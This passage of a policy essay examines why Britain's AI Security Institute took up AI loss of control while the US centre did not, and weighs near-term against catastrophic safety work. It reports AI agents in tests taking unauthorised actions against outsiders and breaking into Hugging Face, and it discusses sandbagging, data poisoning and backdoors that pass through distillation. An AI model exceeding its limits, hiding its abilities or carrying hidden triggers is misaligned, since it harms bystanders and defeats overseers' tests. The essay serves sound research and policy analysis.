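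Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham hopes members will agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. He needs the agreement of the United States, whose president called the danger a hoax in September.

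The Budget committed another £500 million to testing frontier AI, using AI for cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The Prime Minister's Office did not break down the new sum, and much of it may go on keeping out ordinary hackers, so it would be a mistake to count the full £500 million as funding for research on loss of control.

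Burnham's immediate problem was also a cyberattack, which had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the previous week. Investigators had not finished, but he told MPs that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. He also said that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks made the subject urgent for MPs, but if people carried them out with AI as a tool, they are examples of misuse rather than evidence that AI is escaping human control.

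### How the institute got there

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. The UK government then gave the institute the aim of ensuring that Britain and the world were "not caught off guard" by progress at the frontier. That aim requires thinking about AI systems that don't exist yet, which people who write standards for products already on sale have much less reason to do.

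The government also hired people who could do the work. The institute's staff of about 200 includes recruits from intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies. According to The Star, many turned down multimillion-dollar offers to work for at most £145,000 a year, though senior leaders can earn more.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a direct route to the prime minister through its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, whom it also lists as the prime minister's AI adviser. Its advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn about loss of control. One of the three ways AISI hopes to have an effect is "state awareness", meaning that policymakers know what its researchers have found. Writing to the prime minister was an unusually public way to pursue this existing aim.

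AI companies gave the institute early access to their models. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In September the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the British testers. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. By 12 October the institute was testing the newest generation of models.

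The institute can't learn everything it needs to know about recursive self-improvement from finished models, because the process would begin inside the companies. AISI describes "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, while The Star reports that its researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies explain their general methods but keep the details secret. Not knowing those details would be another good reason for the directors to call themselves highly uncertain.

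The institute had also been publishing on loss of control well before the letter. Besides the self-replication benchmark, its agenda gives particular attention to sandbagging during tests. For example, a model might behave badly so rarely that a small test misses it. If it did so once in 10,000 tasks, testers who ran 1,000 tasks would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

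Ten million customers who each gave the model one task a day would see it about a thousand times a day.

The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda on control also covers data poisoning, which it treats as one way for an attacker to take over the actions or goals of an otherwise harmless system. Its researchers didn't have to stop working on near-term engineering risks to study control, and some of the same defences could help with both.

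In July 2026 the AI Security Institute had a small control failure of its own, when models in its cybersecurity tests took unauthorised actions against real people uninvolved in the tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the institute's report, describes the most serious case as an attempt to tamper with outside software, which caused no real-world harm. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

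The institute strengthened the barriers around its tests and also investigated why the models had ignored their limits. The barriers protect outsiders no matter how a model behaves. But businesses increasingly let agents work unsupervised for long periods, and they need to know whether an agent will respect its limits without a barrier.

The Loss of Control Observatory, which the British government funds, counted over 300 reports of AI loss of control in July, nearly twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The count includes systems that lied or ignored instructions, so many of the incidents may have been minor. The count may also have risen because more people were using agents, or because news coverage encouraged them to report problems.

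After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, MPs wanted to know what ministers would do. In a letter published by UK Parliament, one MP asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether the government was considering new legal requirements.

The government gave part of its answer on 12 October, seven weeks before the directors wrote to Burnham. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named loss of control as a risk that laws protecting hospitals and utilities might need to cover. Officials had begun planning for major AI-agent incidents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for, and were also looking at ways to report near misses.

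Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told companies in the same announcement, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." A month earlier he had doubted the argument that these risks could lead to extinction, but his doubts evidently didn't stop him from acting on loss of control.

### The test of December 2026

On 1 December the institute published the result of its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its researchers built the network in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. The network has stronger security than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never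 broke in. The institute had reported the first success on its small, weakly defended network only in April.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that it can do this reliably in the same conditions. If its true success rate were only 78%, it would succeed 12 times running about once in 20 tries:

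0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

However, the test conditions favored the model. The testers had switched off its safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

This was mainly a test for misuse, but it also bears on loss of control, because a model that can break into a well-defended network may also be able to escape from one. The testers told the models to attack, so they learned nothing about whether the models would do so unasked. The July incident is better evidence on that question, although nobody designed it as an experiment. The directors presumably knew about both the test and the incident when they wrote to Burnham.

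### What the United States asked

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that led to the American framework for testing frontier models, which officials finished by early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes voluntary tests meant to show before release whether a model could carry out cyberattacks. CBS News reported that the White House had not published the framework as of 10 September, so it may cover more than officials have said.

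Officials completed the framework within weeks of the break-ins by rogue agents. The break-ins became public only after Trump had signed the order, so they can't explain why he wanted a framework. They could have led officials to add tests of whether models act without permission, but the White House announced only tests of hacking ability.

The American centre was badly placed to ask a broader question. ABC News reported that by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, but its officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Under an informal arrangement, outsiders can't easily find out who sets the centre's tasks or who decides what happens to a finding the White House dislikes.

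American officials may still be studying loss of control in secret. Britain's institute also shares much of its research only with selected agencies and companies. A comparison of the two governments can cover only their public work, so it overstates the difference between them if the Americans are more secretive.

### Which explanations fit both countries?

Five things might have led Britain's institute to go further than the American centre in taking up loss of control. The last column of the table shows whether each could explain the difference by itself.

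| Possible cause | Britain in 2026 | United States in 2026 | Enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Over 100, with £66 million a year for the institute | About 60 staff of all kinds, with $10 million a year | Possibly |
| Access to new models | Early and voluntary, with a 17-day interruption | Early and formally voluntary | No |
| Measured trends | The institute publishes its own | The centre no longer publishes | Possibly |
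| Public incidents | Several | Several | No |
| Head of government | Wants human control on the G20's agenda | Calls the danger a hoax | Possibly |

Access to models doesn't explain why some bodies take up loss of control, because the Americans had at least as much access as the British. Most of the leading companies are American, and in September the White House tried to get them to show new models to its agencies first. A body probably needs access to write a letter like the British one, since its staff could hardly describe trends in models they had never tested. But a body with access can use it only to test for hacking.

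Both countries also experienced incidents. The attack on Hugging Face involved American companies, so if anything it should have affected the American government more. The same event can support different policies, because an official who sees an AI agent break into a company can ask how good these models are at hacking, or why this one attacked without being told to. The American framework deals with hacking ability, while Britain's institute has investigated both questions.

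Technical staff are a stronger explanation, but the evidence suggests they are not the whole explanation. The British institute's founding document listed loss of control before the institute had built up its present team, so those staff did not introduce the subject, though they later produced a benchmark, an inquiry and a letter on it. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers on AI takeover, as its head of AI safety in 2024, but little public work on the subject followed. Japan's government is now expanding its institute quickly, and the institute's plans have expanded to include weapons and serious misuse but not loss of control.

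The effect of measured trends is harder to judge. American officials could read the British figures, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that evaluators in the United States use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. If both governments had the figures, the figures themselves can't explain the difference between them. It may still matter who produces the figures, because a report from the government's own scientists is harder for a minister to ignore than a foreign one, especially once it is public.

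The trend that Woollacott reports is also a trend in hacking, so the obvious response is to test for hacking, as the White House did. Connecting the trend to loss of control takes a further argument, and Britain had people whose job was to make that argument and who were free to publish it.

Prime Minister Burnham's interest clearly affected what happened after the letter. He had it published, created a cabinet committee on AI and put the subject at the top of his plans for the G20. But the research itself may not need a sympathetic leader. Britain's institute studied loss of control under Sunak, Keir Starmer and Burnham, even as its name changed. In 2025 Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, told MPs that Britain could not "afford to ignore" risks from the models themselves.

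Burnham's language also changed after the research was well under way. In September, when MPs asked him about a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, he acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell. By late November he was talking about AI that improves itself without human direction. This timing suggests that he formed his view from the evidence, rather than asking the institute for evidence to support a view he already held.

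But Burnham also spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. He was dealing with a national emergency too, the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. His officials' warning, the calls and the attack all came within about a week, and nobody outside Downing Street can say which influenced him most.

### What two countries cannot show

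Staff, published measurements and the head of government all differ between the two countries, and all three point the same way. Any one of them could be the cause, or any pair, or all three together, which leaves

2³ − 1 = 7

possible explanations. With only two countries, the comparison fits all seven equally well. The American centre also lost its leader and its habit of publishing under a president who dismisses the danger, so these may be effects of his attitude as much as separate causes.

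Two other differences between Britain and the United States could each explain much of what happened in 2026. The British founders listed loss of control as a subject for their institute, while the American founders put their institute in a standards agency and gave it standards to write. The United States also has most of the leading AI companies, so its government has more to lose if fear of AI slows them down.

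Other countries provide a little evidence. South Korea has put loss of control into its institute's remit, but the institute's published experiments are about other things, so including a topic in a founding document isn't enough to lead to research on it. Japan's example makes it unlikely that money alone explains whether a national body takes up loss of control, at least in the short run.

Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries that want help with the safety of frontier models, which may allow a better test. If Japan accepts and its institute then starts work on loss of control under the same prime minister and host agency, a lack of expertise had probably held it back. If its researchers learn the British methods but use them only to test for hacking and weapons, the priorities of the people they answer to are the likelier explanation.

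## Is the near-term focus a sound choice?

A near-term focus is a sound choice for a small safety body if somebody else in its government is responsible for catastrophic risks. Otherwise, it leaves a dangerous gap. Research on a fault such as data poisoning helps with some larger dangers, and experiments support the first steps of the argument for this. But this research would do little about several other ways AI could cause a catastrophe, because they don't start with corrupted data.

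### The case for starting small

In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article for Tech Policy Press, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) argues that governments should treat AI safety as the newest branch of safety engineering, and extinction as one concern among many. Early aircraft inspections were simple, and engineers developed today's strict airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures. Kasirzadeh expects AI standards to develop in the same way. On this view, a body that investigates data leaks and backdoors now will have trained staff and tested methods when something worse happens.

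The comparison with aviation is limited because the industry survived each crash and engineers could learn from it, but nobody could learn from an extinction. Kasirzadeh accepts that AI presents "fundamentally different challenges". The argument works best for dangers that first appear on a small scale, as loss of control did when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment.

Some of Kasirzadeh's proposals would help with both small and large risks. One is a confidential database, like the one in aviation, for companies to report near misses, such as a model leaking a customer's address or ignoring an order to stop. Another is a set of independent panels that would audit models and repeat companies' tests.

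Early results can also build trust. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025) gives the example of facial recognition. Since 2017 NIST has tested algorithms that developers submit voluntarily, and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Buyers can use the rankings to choose a product. An agency with that record would find it easier to bring companies and researchers together to agree on how to measure a new risk.

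The Brookings article calls existential risk speculative and distracting, but it counts biological weapons and cyberattacks among the real risks a testing agency should address. It therefore supports testing present-day models, including for catastrophic misuse, but does not support a body that works only on everyday faults.

Near-term work also helps people who are being harmed now or soon will be. Richards and colleagues think preventing this suffering should come first because researchers have already documented it. Kasirzadeh points out that people who will never agree on the chance of extinction can still agree that driverless cars should obey speed limits.

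### Do researchers already treat safety this way?

Kasirzadeh's case for a broader view of safety draws on *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of published research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of academic papers, Web of Science and Scopus, for work that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on 1 November 2023, the day the United States announced its safety institute. They found 2,666 papers this way and 117 more by following references to and from 11 influential papers. They read the papers and kept 383.

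They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group covered "noise and outliers", such as a system misreading a slightly blurred picture. They classed poisoned training data and backdoors as adversarial attacks. The few papers that directly discussed existential risk were in the smallest group, "undesirable behavior". About two-thirds of the 383 papers proposed or tested a practical remedy.

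The review shows that a body working on poisoned data is doing what many researchers would call safety research. It is weaker evidence about how much attention each risk receives. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept only those that gave safe AI as a motive. The review left out most preprints and the online forums where people discuss existential risk at length. In any case, a government can't judge how large a danger is from the number of papers on it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say they don't want to diminish the importance of existential risk.

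### Can countries and researchers divide the work?

A small country could leave tests of self-replication to Britain, and in return share what it learns about its own language and local frauds.

Dividing the work among groups succeeds only if someone takes on each part. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) warns that when groups divide the work too neatly, they can miss problems that belong to both. For example, a backdoor that makes a hospital's AI give worse advice to one ethnic group is both a security fault and a form of bias, so the security team and the fairness team could each assume that the other will look for it.

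Such teams may not know each other well. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers, who study bias, fairness and accountability. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 216 keywords and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers: 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 on both.

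Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of these papers, linking those who had co-written one. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. Of these chains, 58% passed through the best-connected 1% of authors, and 88.1% passed through the top 5%.

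The second result is less striking than it looks. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the chains, so most of this dependence on a few people is unrelated to the divide. The distances between researchers are better evidence of a divide, since only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels. Even so, 51% of the researchers in the network had published on both subjects, by the study's own keyword measure.

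Roytburg and Miller think that the gap between AI safety and AI ethics carries over into government. They write that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics doesn't deal with catastrophic risks. A small country that relied on only one of these sources would get an incomplete account of AI's risks.

In a more encouraging follow-up, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,550 papers published up to July 2025 and found that the two fields' writing is becoming more alike, though they suspect AI writing tools explain part of this. Both fields now study data poisoning, misleading benchmarks and weak governance. Poisoning may therefore be a good subject for a body that wants the two fields to work together.

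### Who is responsible for the rare disasters?

When a train crashes, everyone knows which ministry is responsible, but it is much less clear who should prepare for an AI system that nobody can stop. A safety body that works only on present-day faults may leave that preparation undone while appearing to handle it.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the public and policymakers "extremely unprepared" for rapid progress in AI. They think the present course will probably end in catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI since 2000.

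Barnett and Scher want governments to build the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide if they decide to. This "Off Switch", as Barnett and Scher call it, would require ways to monitor specialised chips, check that other countries are keeping an agreement, and respond to an emergency. They list about 400 research questions on these and related subjects. A safety body could make every chatbot in its country more reliable without answering any of the questions about how to order or enforce a halt.

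Barnett and Scher's forecast is open to the same objections as other high estimates of extinction risk, but the case for preparing doesn't depend on the forecast. A government that expects AI to remain under control might still want to be able to stop a dangerous project. Barnett and Scher add that the same monitoring would help against terrorism. They also admit that an Off Switch would be difficult to build and that a halt would delay the benefits of AI. They rate the risk of harmful permanent rule under a halt as medium, the same as under today's light regulation.

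Governments have since made some progress. Britain, for example, has begun planning for major incidents involving AI agents. But Britain already had a body that studied loss of control, so its planning doesn't show that a body focused on near-term risks would have raised the subject.

A good record on small faults can also make people overconfident about large ones. On the day the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, company managers were on board to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time accident. Preventing falls and crushed fingers was worthwhile, but the injury record was little evidence of the state of the well. Similarly, a model that rarely leaks data or insults its users may still have a backdoor.

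### How far does work on poisoning carry over?

Richards and colleagues claim that researchers can reduce existential risk by working on tangible problems, without making extinction a global priority. Data poisoning is a good test of this claim because one can describe each step between a faulty product and a disaster.

The 250-document study supports the first steps. Souly and colleagues also ran some of their fine-tuning experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service, so an attacker may not need to break into a company to tamper with a version of its model.

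A backdoor could then spread from one model to others. Developers often make a small, cheap model by "distillation", which means training it (the "student") to imitate a larger one (the "teacher"). The student can learn from the text the teacher generates. If the developer has access to the teacher's internal workings, the student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain much more information than the text.

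Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained two teachers to refuse almost any request that contained a trigger, then trained four students on ordinary, unpoisoned instructions. With the most successful of four triggers, a combination of common words, students that learned only from the teacher's text refused at most 3% of triggered requests, while those that learned from the full probabilities refused between 19% and 85.5%.

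Text can carry a backdoor too, if the trigger gets into the student's training data. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put the meaningless string "tq" into 150 of the 3,000 prompts they used for distillation. When the string came at the end of the prompt, Qwen students that learned from text alone refused 62% of triggered requests, and those that also used the teacher's probabilities refused 95%. For Llama and Gemma students, the 150 poisoned examples were enough by themselves to create the backdoor. Students trained on them without any teacher refused 87–93% of the time.

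A tester could easily miss an inherited backdoor. In the same experiments, the Gemma teachers refused wherever the trigger appeared, but their students refused only when it came at the end. Someone who knew the teacher's trigger and tried it in the middle of a sentence would wrongly conclude that the student had no backdoor. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing teacher and student on the same inputs, with the trigger in several positions.

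High test scores can spread more easily than backdoors. In another experiment, Mansurov and colleagues trained teacher models on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test. Student models then learned only from the teachers' answers to unrelated instructions, yet their average score rose from 26% to 31%. In a check on one small model, the student of a teacher without this training didn't improve. Benchmarks could therefore mislead a safety body even if the developer never trained the model on the test.

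The table sets out the whole path from poisoned data to an existential catastrophe.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Poisoned documents create a backdoor | Experiments on models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| The backdoor makes a model answer harmful requests | Fine-tuning experiments, mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters |
| It survives a company's safety training | Conflicting studies |
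| It passes to another model | Experiments on models of up to 4 billion parameters, with harmless refusals |
| An attacker uses it to disable several critical services at once | Conjecture |
| Backup systems fail and very many people die | Conjecture |
| Humanity never recovers | Conjecture |

The fifth step is where an ordinary fault could become a catastrophic one. Suppose that ten hospitals and power companies use unrelated AI systems, and that each system is out of action on 1% of days. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten will fail on a given day is

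0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

which is practically zero. If all ten systems are students of one poisoned teacher, the faults are no longer independent, and an attacker who knows the trigger might be able to disable them together. But the attacker would have to get the trigger into every system, and a well-run hospital can go back to working by hand. No published experiment covers these later steps.

Some of the work on data poisoning also applies to catastrophic risks. Checking where data came from can prevent a backdoor, but it won't stop a model from misbehaving for other reasons. Separate controls on what a model is allowed to do are more widely useful, because they help whether the cause is a backdoor, a hacker or a model pursuing a goal of its own.

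### Which catastrophes would it leave untouched?

Barnett and Scher name four routes to catastrophe: misuse, loss of control, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule. Each could happen even with clean training data.

A terrorist could get help with a biological weapon from a model that has no backdoor. A model could acquire a harmful goal during ordinary training, without an attacker or a trigger. Two great powers could go to war because one feared the other was about to gain a decisive lead in AI.

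Better engineering could even make permanent authoritarian rule more likely. A dictator who wants to watch every citizen needs reliable AI, so a government body that fixed faults in surveillance software would help the dictator. A safety body can work on misuse and loss of control by adding suitable tests, as Britain's has done. The other two dangers call for diplomacy, law and limits on state power, which are mostly outside a technical institute's expertise.

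### Could small harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that small harms and existential risk may not be as separate as this comparison has treated them so far. A "decisive" risk is that one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes extinction or permanent decline. An "accumulative" risk is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

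Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with an imagined world in 2040. Deepfakes have made reasonable public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets collapse, people are too distrustful to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier harms would have threatened humanity by itself.

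An example with invented figures shows why the order of events matters. Suppose that such a blackout would have a 1% chance of causing permanent collapse in a healthy society, and that each of five lasting harms doubles the chance. With all five, it is

1% × 2⁵ = 32%

Repairing any one of them would halve the risk, to 16%. A body that reduced fraud or protected banks from faulty AI could then be lowering existential risk without mentioning it. But the same repairs would do little against a superintelligent system that could defeat even a healthy society.

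One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but most economies recovered, so it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could keep track of so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks that regulators could learn to watch for warning signs, but acknowledges that they still need better ways to recognise when disruptions have become critical.

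Other philosophers have begun to use the distinction. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses it to argue that a debate about how humanity might survive AI has considered too few of the ways a catastrophe could begin. The accumulative path is therefore worth studying, although nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely it is.

The idea gives near-term bodies a better reason for their work but also makes that work harder. Kasirzadeh wants regulators in different fields to share data and look for harms that make one another worse, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI, similar to controls on nuclear weapons. A body that fixes one product at a time does neither. Japan's institute might be unusually well placed for the first task,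 because the dozen ministries and agencies that slow it down also see what AI is doing in hospitals, farms and transport.

### What would each side have to show?

Defenders of the near-term focus would need to show that the skills it builds carry over to other kinds of faults. They could test this by having one team secretly train some models to hide their abilities during tests and leave others unaltered. Two groups of equally qualified testers, only one of which had a year's experience with data poisoning, would then try to identify the altered models. If the experienced group did no better, critics would have good reason to doubt that work on small faults prepares a safety body for large ones.

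Defenders of the near-term focus would also have to say who is responsible for the risks the body leaves out. If they say another department is handling those risks, critics could reasonably ask for the name of the office, its budget and some evidence of its work. A defender who relies on accumulative risk should be able to name at least two harms that make each other worse, and show that reducing one reduces the other.

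Critics have to show that a small body could do something useful about catastrophe. Many of MIRI's 400 questions are too large for 30 people, but some would make manageable projects. For example, a body could run an exercise to test whether officials can identify every data centre running a particular model and get it shut down within a day. People who think the risk of extinction is absurd could accept the result, because a government might need to do the same after a cyberattack.

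Such an exercise wouldn't persuade a sceptic that AI is likely to escape control. To do that, critics would need stronger evidence that capable models seek power even when nobody has instructed them to or poisoned their data, and that they keep doing so after developers try to correct them. Critics would also have to show that money spent on this risk would do more good than money spent protecting people from the faults and frauds that already hurt them.
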